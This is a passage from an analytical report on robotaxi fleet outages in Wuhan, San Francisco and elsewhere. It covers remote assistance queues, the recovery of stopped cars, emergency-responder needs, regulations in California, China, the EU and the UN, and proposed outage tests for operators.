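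A slow answer can also be worse than no connection. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. On 20 December the cars were still connected but waited at intersections, apparently because a long queue did not count as a lost connection. The driverless truck company Aurora has a rule that covers both cases. Its trucks should perform a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if a remote assistant does not respond "for whatever reason", according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. A robotaxi could apply the same rule with a timer, leaving the intersection and pulling over at the nearest curb after, say, 60 seconds without an answer.

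### What Waymo changed

Waymo's most important fix reduces the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as having a power cut and tell its cars. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said that a car at a dark traffic light then doesn't "even need to reach out to remote assistance", as quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the queueing example, this is like removing most of the callers, which helps more than any realistic increase in agents. But it works only for dark traffic lights. After an earthquake, cars would also need help with rubble, crowds and closed roads, and a message about power cuts wouldn't help with those.

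A second fix is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly rise. On 20 December Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, told the March hearing that the company had not stopped at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo had also relied on the utility's estimates that power would return sooner than it did. Both reasons are understandable, but a company that is alerted early can refuse new bookings while it finishes the trips in progress.

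Waymo also told the hearing that it had set up a form of triage for operational problems, given its hotline staff more training and improved its staffing for major incidents. These changes are harder to judge because Cooper could not say how many staff had been added, and the company would not disclose when it would be able to respond faster. The changes had not ended mass stalls by 4 July 2026, when more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in a parking area at San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026).

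Outside experts wanted regulators to require more. In a Reuters story published by Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. She and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The queueing example supports the permit proposal, because a shared fault in a fleet of 1,000 cars can produce ten times as many calls as in a fleet of 100, while the number of agents needed on an ordinary day grows more slowly than the fleet.

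Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required operators to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. That limit would have applied to the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the line, but the law sets no such limit for passengers. A separate bill, SB 1246, would set statewide emergency response standards for remote operators and local technicians. It was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly on 19 August, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026).

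The CPUC questioned Waymo about the stoppages in January, and the company at first claimed that the numbers were confidential. By mid-August the commission had approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). San Francisco had asked the commission to make emergency planning an early priority, but *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision from September, covers permits, airports and vehicle exemptions, and none of its headings concerns the power cut.

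### Whether anyone could reach the Wuhan cars

In the San Francisco outage, nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, while in Wuhan police and company staff went from car to car and towed many of them away. If the Wuhan cars had only been waiting for answers from busy agents, most of them should have started moving again as the agents worked through the queue. They apparently did not, which suggests that remote staff either could not reach the cars or could not restart them.

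Some voice calls did get through, and an agent answered one passenger's SOS call within twenty seconds. If that call traveled over the car's own mobile link, the link was working in at least one stopped car, and the fault was somewhere beyond it, perhaps in the servers that handle driving. But this is only one call, and the SOS button may have a separate connection.

Lu's car may be a second exception. He reported that it moved only after the SOS system responded, which could mean that somebody moved it remotely. The simpler explanation is that the Apollo Go driver who came with the police moved it.

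Apart from this, press reports of the evening describe the actions of customer service agents, police and field staff, but not those of Apollo Go's remote assistants. The reports don't establish how many assistants were on duty, whether they also answered passengers, whether they could see the stopped cars on their screens, or when they first noticed a problem. Zhu, the Tongji University professor, told Wang that a broken link can hinder remote monitoring as well as intervention, so the assistants may have seen little of what was happening.

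The answer affects which remedy would have worked. If the link or the servers were down, extra remote assistants could not have helped the cars, and Apollo Go would have needed them to answer phones instead. If the cars could still receive advice, more assistants or better triage might have cleared some lanes before any crew arrived. Either way, Apollo Go needed to deal with the queue of passengers' calls. The agent who spoke to City News Service seemed unaware of the wider failure, so sending every agent a notice about it, with advice for callers in traffic lanes, would have been a simple improvement.

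An alert like Waymo's could also have helped in both cases. A monitoring system can count cars that stop or lose contact as easily as it counts requests, and ten within a few minutes would clearly indicate a shared fault. The system would have to run separately from the servers the cars depend on, or the same failure could disable the alert.

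## Moving stopped cars off the road

A stopped car blocks its lane until someone restarts it, drives it away or tows it, even if the passenger's call is answered quickly. On 31 March, about a hundred cars across Wuhan needed this at the same time.

### The order of recovery

Clearing the road starts with a list of every stopped car, including its road, direction of travel, lane and number of passengers. On an elevated road, a small positioning error can make the car appear to be on the street underneath, and a crew that enters the wrong carriageway may have to drive to the next exit and turn back. If the car stopped as soon as it lost contact, its last reported position is still correct. If it kept driving, the company needs to locate it using other sources, such as traffic cameras or the passenger's phone.

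Wuhan's police learned of many stopped cars from the public. Calls came in "one after another", according to Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic*. No published account mentions a shared list of the cars. The passing officers who rescued Zhou may have been searching the road for stopped cars.

With a list, the police and the company can decide which cars to reach first. An occupied car in a fast lane just past a bend has a much higher priority than an empty car at a curb. A car also gets higher priority if it blocks an ambulance route or keeps a tow truck from reaching other cars.

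Police have to slow the traffic or close the lane behind a stopped car on a fast road before anyone walks up to it. One closure can protect several cars on the same stretch, so clearing a road section by section may be quicker than crossing the city each time to reach the most dangerous car.

Passengers usually get out before the crew moves the car. But if someone can drive it, passengers may be safer staying belted in until the next exit than walking across traffic lanes. Luka left the expressway this way after the police found someone to drive the car.

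Restarting the automated driving system is the quickest way to move a car because remote staff can do it without traveling, but it requires a working link and a car that can still drive itself. Manual driving requires a person for each car and usable controls. Smith's comparison of robotaxis on the Stanford CIS website describes two generations of Apollo Go cars in Wuhan in early 2025. Both had steering wheels, but the newer model's had a cover that a crew might have had to remove first. Towing works even if the car has no power, but the truck has to get through the queue the car caused.

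TechNode reports that crews towed the malfunctioning cars. Luka's car could still be driven, so its motor, steering and brakes worked. If most of the others were in the same state, Apollo Go may have towed them because it had too few drivers nearby, but no account explains the choice.

### How long it takes to clear a hundred cars

Neither Baidu nor the police have published how many crews and tow trucks went out, which cars they reached first, when each car left the road, or how many cars the crews drove, towed or restarted. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the recovery was slow because there were too few crews, or because the crews could not find the cars or were stuck in traffic.

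All stranded passengers were out by the early hours of 1 April, the only timing available. If the last passenger got out at 02:00, about five hours after the first calls to the police, rescuers emptied an average of 20 cars an hour.

An invented example shows how much the order matters. Suppose ten crews have to clear 100 occupied cars, 30 of them on fast roads. A crew takes 10 minutes to reach a car, 5 to get the passengers out and 15 to move the car. Each car stopped on a fast road has a 1% chance of a collision per hour, the same illustrative rate used earlier.

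| Order of work | Last passenger on a fast road out | Last passenger anywhere out | Last car off the fast roads | Last car moved | Expected collisions on fast roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visit per car, in random order | Up to 285 min | 285 min | Up to 300 min | 300 min | 0.8 |
| One visit per car, fast roads first | 75 min | 285 min | 90 min | 300 min | 0.3 |
| Empty every car, then return to move them, fast roads first both times | 45 min | 150 min | 225 min | 400 min | 1.0 |

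Starting with the fast roads cuts the expected collisions by more than half without lengthening the job. Emptying every car before moving any gets passengers out sooner, but it leaves empty cars in fast lanes for longer and makes every crew travel twice. The best plan is probably for crews to clear each fast-road car in one visit while phone agents help passengers in cars at the curb leave on their own.

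The example leaves out police lane closures, which would lower the collision risk in every row. It also assumes that crews can get through. If traffic jams doubled the travel time to 20 minutes, the second plan would take 400 minutes instead of 300.

### How a car leaves the minimal risk condition

Standards and regulations describe in detail how a failing car should stop, but give much less detail on what should happen next. Kröger and Brettin, engineers at ETH Zurich and the Technical University of Braunschweig, examine this gap for privately owned cars overseen by a trained person at a distance, here called a remote agent, who has to decide what to do with a stopped car.

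The decision depends on why the car stopped. Their list of nearly 30 reasons has three groups:

- failures while the car is within its intended operating conditions, such as a crash, a software error, a power failure or a lost radio link
- reaching the limits of those conditions
- events that the designers did not expect or allow for, including misbehaving passengers

The entry for radio links separates long interruptions, short ones such as dead spots, and failures of the traffic management system, including cyberattacks. A car that has driven into a dead spot may only need to move a short distance. If an attacker has broken into the control center, restarting the cars could be dangerous even after the connection returns.

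The remote agent can leave the car where it is, have it rejoin traffic, or have it limp a short distance, with reduced abilities, to a better place. If a fault stops a car in a highway lane, Kröger and Brettin want the agent to check whether it can limp to the shoulder. If the car stopped because it met conditions it wasn't designed for, they want an immediate check on whether it can continue the trip. On a city street, the agent has more time because traffic is slower.

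Driving a faulty car slowly off the road can also make matters worse. The connection may drop halfway, or the car may swerve into a faster lane and stop there. Nearby drivers who have got used to the stationary car may be surprised when it moves.

European Union rules allow a fully automated car to leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin report that the ISO standard on minimal risk maneuvers, ISO 23793-1:2024, always requires a person to interact with the system before operation resumes. National rules differ on what that person does. In Germany, the remote agent checks and accepts maneuvers that the car proposes. In Switzerland, if the automated driving system cannot move the car, only a driver on site may move it.

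Requiring a person to be involved in moving a stopped car makes sense because the car may have an officer at its window, a passenger halfway out of the door, or someone underneath it. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped, then moved again and dragged a pedestrian 20 feet (about six metres), according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

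Requiring a person to approve each restart adds little delay when one car stops, but it creates another queue when a hundred do. If the link is back and each check takes two minutes, ten remote agents can approve 100 restarts in 20 minutes. If the link is still down, crews have to do the checks at the cars, and recovery takes as long as they need to get there.

### A car in a middle lane with no link

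Kröger and Brettin use scenario trees to work through such decisions. Each tree starts from one cause and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions, leading to different outcomes. They developed trees for five of the reasons on their list in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Their printed example covers a failure of the car's internal power supply.

The table below applies the same method to a robotaxi stopped in the middle lane of a ring road after losing its link. The questions are adapted to Wuhan rather than copied from a published tree.

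| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the link working again? | Go to 2 | Go to 5 |
| 2. Do the self-check and the remote agent confirm that the car can sense, steer and brake normally? | Go to 3 | Go to 4 |
| 3. Does the company know that the cause of the outage is gone? | Rejoin traffic when there is a safe gap | Drive to the next exit, stop off the road and end the trip |
| 4. Can the car still make a short move to a shoulder, with police holding traffic if necessary? | Limp to the shoulder | Go to 5 |
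| 5. Has someone with authority to move the car reached it? | Go to 6 | Stay, with belts on and police closing the lane, then return to 1 |
| 6. Can that person drive it? | Drive it to the next exit | Tow it |

When the link is down and nobody is at the scene, the car loops between questions 1 and 5. For Luka, this lasted until the police found a driver. More remote agents would not have shortened the loop, because they can help only when the link works.

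The loop can occur even when the car's own driving is fine, because the car cannot resume without a person under the ISO rule and no remote agent can reach it. A car without a link that stops in a middle lane must therefore wait there for a crew, which is another reason for it to reach a shoulder or an exit before stopping.

A control at the car could be another way to move it. Kröger and Brettin note that the ISO standards leave open whether the human operator is on board or remote. If regulators accepted a trained police officer in that role, the officer could close the lane, check around the car and press a button that makes the car drive to the nearest shoulder. An ordinary passenger would be poorly suited to the role because they cannot easily check for traffic or people close to the car from the back seat.

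The questions in the trees have no probabilities attached, so the trees can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it would happen. In most cases the groups examined, the car could stop safely. Many of the chains ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, which puts a heavy responsibility on the remote agent.

### When every option is too dangerous

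Sometimes it is too dangerous for a stopped car either to stay where it is or to move. For example, a car with failing side sensors in the middle lane of an elevated road might be hit by a truck if it stays, or hit one if it changes lanes. Kröger and Brettin recognize that a remote agent may have to choose between two dangerous options, and that the choice could have legal consequences.

They mainly suggest preventing the choice from arising. A car should not drive on a road where stopping would leave it in unacceptable danger that nobody could resolve, they suggest, even if it normally handles that road well. They also suggest letting the car go a little further to a more acceptable place. For Wuhan, this could mean keeping robotaxis off stretches of ring road without shoulders unless they can reach an exit after losing their connection.

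Such a restriction would slow many trips by keeping the cars off ring roads, which connect distant parts of the city. It would also be too strict if it applied to every possible fault, because any car, with or without a human driver, can lose power in a middle lane. A reasonable limit would cover faults likely to affect many cars at once, since police can protect one stranded car much sooner than a hundred.

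A lane change that is too dangerous in moving traffic may be safe once police have stopped the other vehicles, so the remote agent needs to be in contact with the police as well as with the car.

Kröger and Brettin warn that fleets bring problems that private cars don't, such as too little room on a shoulder for several vehicles. Someone therefore has to assign the spaces after an outage.

### What police and fire crews need

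San Francisco had this problem on a smaller scale in 2023, when the cluster of about ten robotaxis in North Beach could not clear the road, according to the court record that Tandon and colleagues cite. The cars were probably Cruise's. The State Assembly's paper describes a series of Cruise incidents that August, days after the company won permission to expand, including cars that froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews.

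Cruise had similar trouble the year before. On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 of its cars lost contact with the company's servers, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, an article on a DeepLearning.AI website. The article reports at least four such losses of contact since May of that year, which left cars unable to move for long periods. In what was probably the same June incident, several cars blocked a street for hours until staff came and moved them, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours*. Cruise recovered the cars partly by remote assistance and partly by hand. So the industry knew almost four years before the Wuhan outage that losing contact with a server could strand a fleet in traffic.

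Emergency crews who find such a car need to reach someone at the company immediately, but a phone line alone is too slow for a large outage. Dispatchers' calls to Waymo during San Francisco's power cut averaged five minutes, so one dispatcher would need more than eight hours to report 100 cars separately. A live list or map of stopped cars, shared with the police, would avoid most of those calls. It should also show which cars are occupied and which already have a crew on the way.

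Crews also need to be able to disable the car before they move it, so that an officer leaning into it knows it will not drive off. In the Austin shooting, responders eventually steered the stopped robotaxi out of the way by hand, according to Tandon and colleagues. In Nashville, a police officer moved a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* on the police news site Officer.com. Moving the cars in both cases required manual controls and someone able to use them.

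Finally, crews need clear authority to move the cars. If an officer is unsure whether the law allows them to drive a company's car, or who would pay for any damage, they may wait for company staff while the lane stays blocked.

### California's rules in 2026

California has written several of these needs into law. The statute that AB 1777 created, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), has other provisions besides the 30-second limit on answering emergency crews. On 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed regulations to go with it. The table compares these rules with the needs of crews facing a fleet that has lost its connection.

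| Need | California's rule | Gap in a Wuhan-style outage |
|---|---|---|
| A quick answer | A person who is aware of all the company's cars on the road picks up within 30 seconds. Each car also has a voice link for responders. | The voice link may fail with the car's connection. |
| Disabling and moving the car | Remote staff can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as directed. | Remote commands need a working link. |
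| A list of stopped cars | The company continuously monitors every car. | The statute does not require the company to share a list with dispatchers. |
| Authority at the scene | In an emergency, police and firefighters get access to the override system, if the car has one, and the company trains them to use it. | Tow crews and other helpers are not covered. |

Officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an emergency area, and the company must instruct its fleet within two minutes. If cars stay in or enter the area, the company can face permit restrictions or a suspension, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Such an order helps clear cars that still work, but not cars that cannot receive the instruction or cannot move.

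The California DMV's rules for commercial services, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, address lost links more directly. Companies need a redundant communications network for monitoring driverless cars. They must also describe what a car can do if the link fails and how staff will deal with a car in a minimal risk condition. Their description of how a car stops after a system failure must include moving it a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable". These are sensible requirements for a permit, but a good written plan does not prove that a company can carry it out for a hundred cars.

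Every company must also give emergency crews an interaction plan that explains how to approach the car, tell whether it is in automated mode, disconnect its power and remove it from the road. Lawyers writing on Inside Global Tech suggest that some equipment requirements, such as the two-way voice device, could conflict with federal authority over vehicle design. If a court agreed, crews could lose part of this access.

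The new rules should also produce the kind of record that is missing for Wuhan. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", which the Assembly's paper defines as a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve or drive the car. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each report to include how many minutes the car stood before a human drove it, and whether staff, police or a tow truck removed it.

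The definition is narrow, however. More than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the power cut ended with the car driving on by itself, so fewer than 64 would clearly have counted. Companies must also flag in their reports when several of their cars block lanes within 50 metres of each other. That rule would cover a cluster like the one in North Beach, but could fail to apply to a hundred cars spread out along Wuhan's ring roads. The DMV would have to find that pattern by comparing separate reports.

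### Who pays for the rescue

When public crews recover robotaxis, the city bears part of the cost of running the service. Smith describes this as a subsidy from first responders to the companies, in cities such as San Francisco and Austin. If two officers had spent 30 minutes on each of 100 cars in Wuhan, the police would have worked a total of 100 hours. The actual figure is unknown. Officers also stood in fast traffic and were unavailable for other emergencies.

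It seems reasonable for a robotaxi company to pay for the extra work its stopped cars create for police. The company saves the cost of a driver, who could often steer to the shoulder, call a tow truck and look after the passengers, and its cars can all fail on the same evening. Police also help stranded human drivers, usually without charging them, and taxes pay for this, so an operator could fairly object to paying for a single breakdown.

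California makes companies cover some of the cost by requiring them to staff the emergency line and train crews, but the statute has no provision for repaying a city for its officers' time. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule, but these notices carry no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's paper. The DMV can now respond to repeated problems by cutting a company's fleet or limiting where and when it operates. In 2023, when the DMV could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, it instead agreed with the company on a voluntary 50% fleet cut.

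Charging companies for public help could encourage them to keep enough crews of their own. But a company that had to pay each time it called the police might delay calling, as Apollo Go's agents in effect did by promising specialists who did not come. Charging for every minute that a car blocks a lane would give the company a reason to call early. California's immobilization reports will already contain much of the information needed to calculate this charge.

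## Testing whether a fleet can handle an outage

California's immobilization reports will describe a mass stop only after it happens. An inspector could find the same weaknesses beforehand by staging an outage with empty cars. The test would cut the cars' communication links, flood the operator with calls and time how quickly its crews respond. So far, regulators have concentrated on whether a single car drives safely.

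### The response after Wuhan

China had no nationwide mandatory safety regulation for automated vehicles in April 2026, according to *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. The first national response that month was the reported pause on new permits. It stopped companies from adding cars, starting new tests or entering more cities, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026), citing Bloomberg. San Vicente reported on 23 July that authorizations had resumed. It is unclear whether companies had to show that their fleets could handle an outage to get permits again.

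In late August, the National People's Congress published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform*, an entry in an incident database, says the outage prompted the draft. This is weak evidence because the entry's summary is AI-generated and the police ministry had already proposed revising the law in 2021. The outage may still have influenced the draft's chapter on automated vehicles.

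As reported by Beijing Youth Daily and, in English, by Cheng (2026) in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, the industry ministry's announcement of its new safety standard does not mention Wuhan. Neither does Shanghai's consultation draft on robotaxi trials. The link between Wuhan and the year's new rules is therefore based on press reports and timing.

### China's national standard

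The government issued the new standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver. It also covers when a car must begin a minimal risk maneuver and how it must do so, according to Beijing Youth Daily. A car that stopped in a fast lane only because it lost its connection would probably not meet the standard.

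The final text covers remote assistance, as TechNode reported, but the most specific wording on lost connections comes from the June version described earlier, which requires a car to handle unstable communication by itself. That version gives a safe stop as an example of a reasonable response, so one could argue that stopping in a traffic lane is safe enough. The ministry's summary of the final text does not mention unstable communication, but the June wording is probably still in the final text, since the two versions are only six weeks apart.

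SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for European industry, reported in *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) that the standard draws on UN rules, including the one on automated lane keeping. The ministry published its first draft before the outage and took comments until 13 April, according to SESEC, so commenters had two weeks to respond to the outage.

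The drafters don't seem to have changed the draft standard's structure after the outage. IGARR's *China* (2026), a regulatory research institute's notice from 26 March, lists 18 changes from the voluntary 2024 standard, and LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists the same 18 headings in June. They include driving tasks (section 5.1 of the March draft) and extra requirements for Level 4 (Appendix C), where a rule on lost connections would most likely appear. The drafters may still have changed the wording within those sections.

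The standard applies to vehicle makers. Inspectors review the maker's safety management and its safety file, and an independent laboratory then tests the car on a track, on roads and in simulation. The ministry's summary does not mention any inspection of call centers or field crews.

### Shanghai's 15-minute rule

Shanghai has gone further on rescue. Under Article 15 of measures in force since 30 October 2026, a company must send staff to an immobilized driverless car within 15 minutes. Article 20 requires one remote safety officer per car, or one per three cars with approval. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide on the Newly Possible website. The guide was compiled using several language models and advises readers to consult the official texts.

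Shanghai's consultation draft has the same staffing ratio (Article 21) but allowed two hours to send staff (Article 15(7)). The draft is undated, so the much shorter deadline in the final measures may or may not be a response to the Wuhan outage. The timing of the final measures doesn't settle the question, because the city's industry commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) had set the previous measures to expire on 31 October 2026.

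The draft requires the company to send someone within 15 minutes, but the person can arrive later. Article 15(7) also covers only tests and trial rides, while Article 15(8) leaves paid pilot services to separate rules. If the final text keeps this division, the deadline may not apply to paying passengers.

Other parts of the draft bear directly on an outage:

- Article 24 requires an emergency plan, with regular training and drills.
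- Article 25 requires operators of driverless cars to have a backup control link.
- Article 26 requires a company to stop its activities immediately after certain events, including any that affect the public, and to report within 24 hours.
- Annex 4, Article 1(9), requires a minimal risk maneuver that can include a lane change.

A car that could only brake in its lane would not meet the last requirement. None of this binds an operator in Wuhan.

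### European and UN rules

The European Commission amended Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's rules for fully automated cars, on 3 March 2026, four weeks before the outage. The clearest new requirement on outside information is in Annex V, which covers cars that park themselves. Point 2.7 requires any outside information such a car relies on to remain available and secure while the system is operating. Point 6.2 allows a car to continue its trip if it briefly misjudges its position and appears to have left its permitted area. A robotaxi could likewise continue its trip during a short gap in its link.

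An amendment to Annex III (Part 2, point 5.7), which applies to more than parking, requires the manufacturer's safety management to cover other organizations involved in putting its cars into use, including service providers. An inspector could cite it when asking about a contractor's call center, although it doesn't specify staffing levels or waiting times.

The EU still limits each type of fully automated vehicle, except self-parking cars, to 1,500 registrations a year under its small-series scheme. That cap would not prevent an outage on the scale of Wuhan's.

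The UN has two matching texts under different treaties, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. China takes part in the treaty behind the global regulation, which each country has to write into its own law. It is not part of the treaty behind UN Regulation No. 185, whose members recognize one another's vehicle approvals. The global regulation covers safety management, documentation, testing and monitoring after cars enter service, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit*. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that China and six other parties asked in November for permission to prepare amendments, with the first drafts due by January 2028. Any UN requirement based on what happened in Wuhan is therefore probably more than a year away.

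### The draft traffic law

Several articles of China's draft law would matter in an outage. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Article 97 holds the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system is driving, which could include an illegal stop in a lane. Article 98 lets police obtain a car's data after a crash, so it might not cover most of the hundred Wuhan cars, which did not crash as far as anyone knows. Article 101 is more useful because it requires officials to assess the road safety risks of automated driving and lets them suspend a system. A fleet outage test could be part of that assessment.

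More national rules may already be in place. 焦作网's *国内智能网联汽车道路测试管理细则更新 加快 L3 级自动驾驶试点落地*, a regional repost of a Xinhua item from 25 November, reports that ministries have issued new test and trial rules with more detail on remote monitoring and accidents. It cites no specific clauses or deadlines.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Before or after the outage |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended | Binding in the EU | Before |
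| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted, but each applies only in countries that take it up | Global regulation approved after, in June 2026 |
| GB 44721-2026 | Issued, binding from 1 July 2027 | First draft before, final text after |
| Shanghai's measures | Binding in Shanghai | Final text after, consultation draft undated |
| Chongqing's expressway test rules | Binding in Chongqing | After, issued 6 May 2026 |
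| Road Traffic Safety Law revision | Draft | After, with an earlier proposal in 2021 |
| Beijing's test specification | Draft of a voluntary standard | Before |

### What Beijing's draft tests leave out

Beijing's draft specification for closed test sites has the most detailed procedures for driverless cars. Baidu should know them well, since 北京市人民政府's drafting note, *《智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车》北京市地方标准编制说明*, lists one of Baidu's companies among the drafters.

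Section 6.8 of the specification contains the driverless tests. In one, the car drives at 60 km/h until a tester asks for a stop at a random moment. The remote safety officer then sends the command or takes control. The car must signal right within three seconds, then slow down and stop in the rightmost lane without braking hard. This is a good test of remote control, but it requires a working link between the car and the officer.

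Another test in section 6.8 triggers a fault in the cameras, millimeter-wave radar, lidar (a laser sensor), electronic controls or power supply at 30 and 60 km/h. A car with nobody on board must stop steadily using its own backup systems, hit nothing and record the fault. It does not have to leave its lane, and the test does not cover a lost link.

Section 6.9 tests the connection between the car and the cloud, but only for security. The car passes if the connection is encrypted to a set standard and detects tampering. A car could pass every item and still stop in a fast lane when its connection drops.

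One general condition in the specification could cover that behavior. A car must not stop for an unclear or improper reason, that is, when nothing in the test scene prevents it from driving normally. If a tester cut the link on an open road, a car that stopped in its lane would arguably fail. Adding the cut as a sixth fault would make clear whether it does.

Other test documents are narrower. ISO (2025) has published test procedures for remote support, but only for low-speed automated vehicles. In January 2025, a Chinese transport association was drafting a voluntary standard on how remote safety officers for robotaxis should work.

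### Five outage tests

The program below tests the whole service, including the staff. "Illustrative" marks are starting points for a regulator to adjust.

| Test | Measure | Pass mark | Source of the mark | Wuhan on public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the link to one car on an expressway | Where it stops and how hard it brakes | Clear of traffic lanes in every run where it can reach a shoulder or exit; braking at no more than 1.7 m/s² unless something is in the way | Lane-change ability from Shanghai's draft; the rest illustrative | Fail if only the link was lost |
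| Cut the link to the whole fleet | Share of cars clear of traffic lanes after five minutes; time until staff get an alert | 95% of cars; alert within two minutes | Illustrative | Very probably a fail on stopping; alert time unknown |
| Flood the call center with 100 calls | Wait for a person; truth of promised arrival times | Two minutes for callers on fast roads, 12 for everyone else; no promise without an assigned crew | Illustrative | Fail for several passengers; share unknown |
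| Disable the SOS route | Time to reach a person another way | Police number on screen within ten seconds; a person within two minutes | Illustrative | Probably a fail |
| Time the crews | Minutes until staff set out, arrive and clear the lane | Set out within 15 minutes | Shanghai's Article 15 | Departure times unknown |
| | | Arrive within 30 minutes on fast roads | Illustrative | Fail for at least one passenger |

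#### One car

The first tests should take place on a closed road. Shanghai's draft rules ban braking tests on public roads and forbid companies from disconnecting a car's data monitoring without permission, so an inspector there would need approval to cut a car's data link in traffic.

Later runs could follow the stages in Chongqing's rules for testing on expressways. A Level 4 car there must first drive at least 10,000 kilometers safely. It then drives on the expressway with safety cars in front and behind, then with only one behind, and finally alone, according to Chongqing's public broadcaster. For a link test, a person should also sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

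The inspector should test three kinds of connection failure. The simplest is a complete loss of connection. The second is an unstable connection that drops and returns every few seconds, which can reveal a car that repeatedly starts and abandons its response. In the third, the network works but the server does not respond, which resembles the waits at San Francisco's dark traffic lights. Each failure should be tested with a free shoulder, a blocked shoulder, and no shoulder but an exit two kilometers ahead. That makes nine scenarios, or 27 runs if each is run three times, as in Beijing's draft.

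The braking limit of 1.7 m/s² is the gentler rate in the simulation of following drivers described earlier. The car may brake harder if it has to avoid something.

This test would have exposed the problem with a single car and no passengers if the Wuhan cars in fast lanes had lost only their links and could have reached a shoulder or exit. It could have missed the problem if their driving systems had failed, in which case the inspector would also have needed Beijing's fault tests.

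#### The whole fleet

The inspector can test in stages, since cutting every link during an ordinary evening would be reckless. The first stage is a simulation that starts from the positions of all the cars on a normal evening and runs their actual software. The inspector can then cut the links to about 20 cars without passengers on a closed stretch of road at night, and finally do the same across a district when traffic is light. Each car on the road needs someone in the driver's seat who can move it, so a full test with 100 cars needs 100 people.

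Five minutes is enough for the three-minute drive to an exit in the earlier example, plus time to find a place to stop. The two-minute alert matches the time California gives a company to tell its fleet to avoid an emergency area.

At a 95% pass mark, a fleet of 1,000 cars could leave 50 in traffic lanes and still pass, and a fleet of 500 could leave 25. About a hundred cars stopped in Wuhan, so even with a fleet of 1,000, Apollo Go would have passed only if at least half of them were out of the lanes. Nobody has published how many were. If fewer cars were in service that evening, the same number stopped in lanes would mean a smaller share of the fleet passed.

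This test could create a security risk, because a permanent switch that disconnects every car would be a valuable target for an attacker. The operator's engineers should therefore block the connections by hand while the inspector watches, then remove the block.

#### The call center

The inspector can run this test without cars. A hundred testers contact support within the same minute, split between the app, the hotline and the in-car channels. Thirty describe a stop on a fast road. A few report an injury, use text only or speak no Chinese. The call center should not know the date of the test, because a manager who does can bring in extra staff.

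The waiting times come from the queueing formula used earlier. Suppose agents keep each call to two minutes and take fast-road callers first. Then 15 agents can reach the last of those 30 callers after two minutes and the last of all 100 callers after 12 minutes. Two minutes is enough to ask about injuries, tell the caller whether to stay in the car and refer them to the police.

Shanghai's ratio of one remote safety officer to three cars would put 34 officers on duty for 100 cars. A company could train them to answer phones when the links are down and they can't supervise the cars. But if the links still work, the officers may be needed most at their screens.

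Passengers in Wuhan waited anywhere from seconds to about half an hour to reach an agent. The failure to provide specialists as promised was a separate problem. If an agent tells a tester that help has set out, the agent should be able to name the crew, and the inspector can then check the crew's position.

#### The SOS route

To test the SOS button, the inspector disables the server that receives SOS calls and leaves the rest of the service running. A tester in a parked car presses the button. Within seconds, the car should detect that the call has failed, try to connect it another way, and display the police number and the car's location. The inspector then repeats the test with the car's mobile connection off, so the tester can call for help only on their own phone.

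The backup control link in Article 25 of Shanghai's draft might not help, because it is for controlling the car. China also has a mandatory standard for emergency calls after accidents, GB 45672-2025, but a robotaxi that stops without hitting anything may not trigger such a call.

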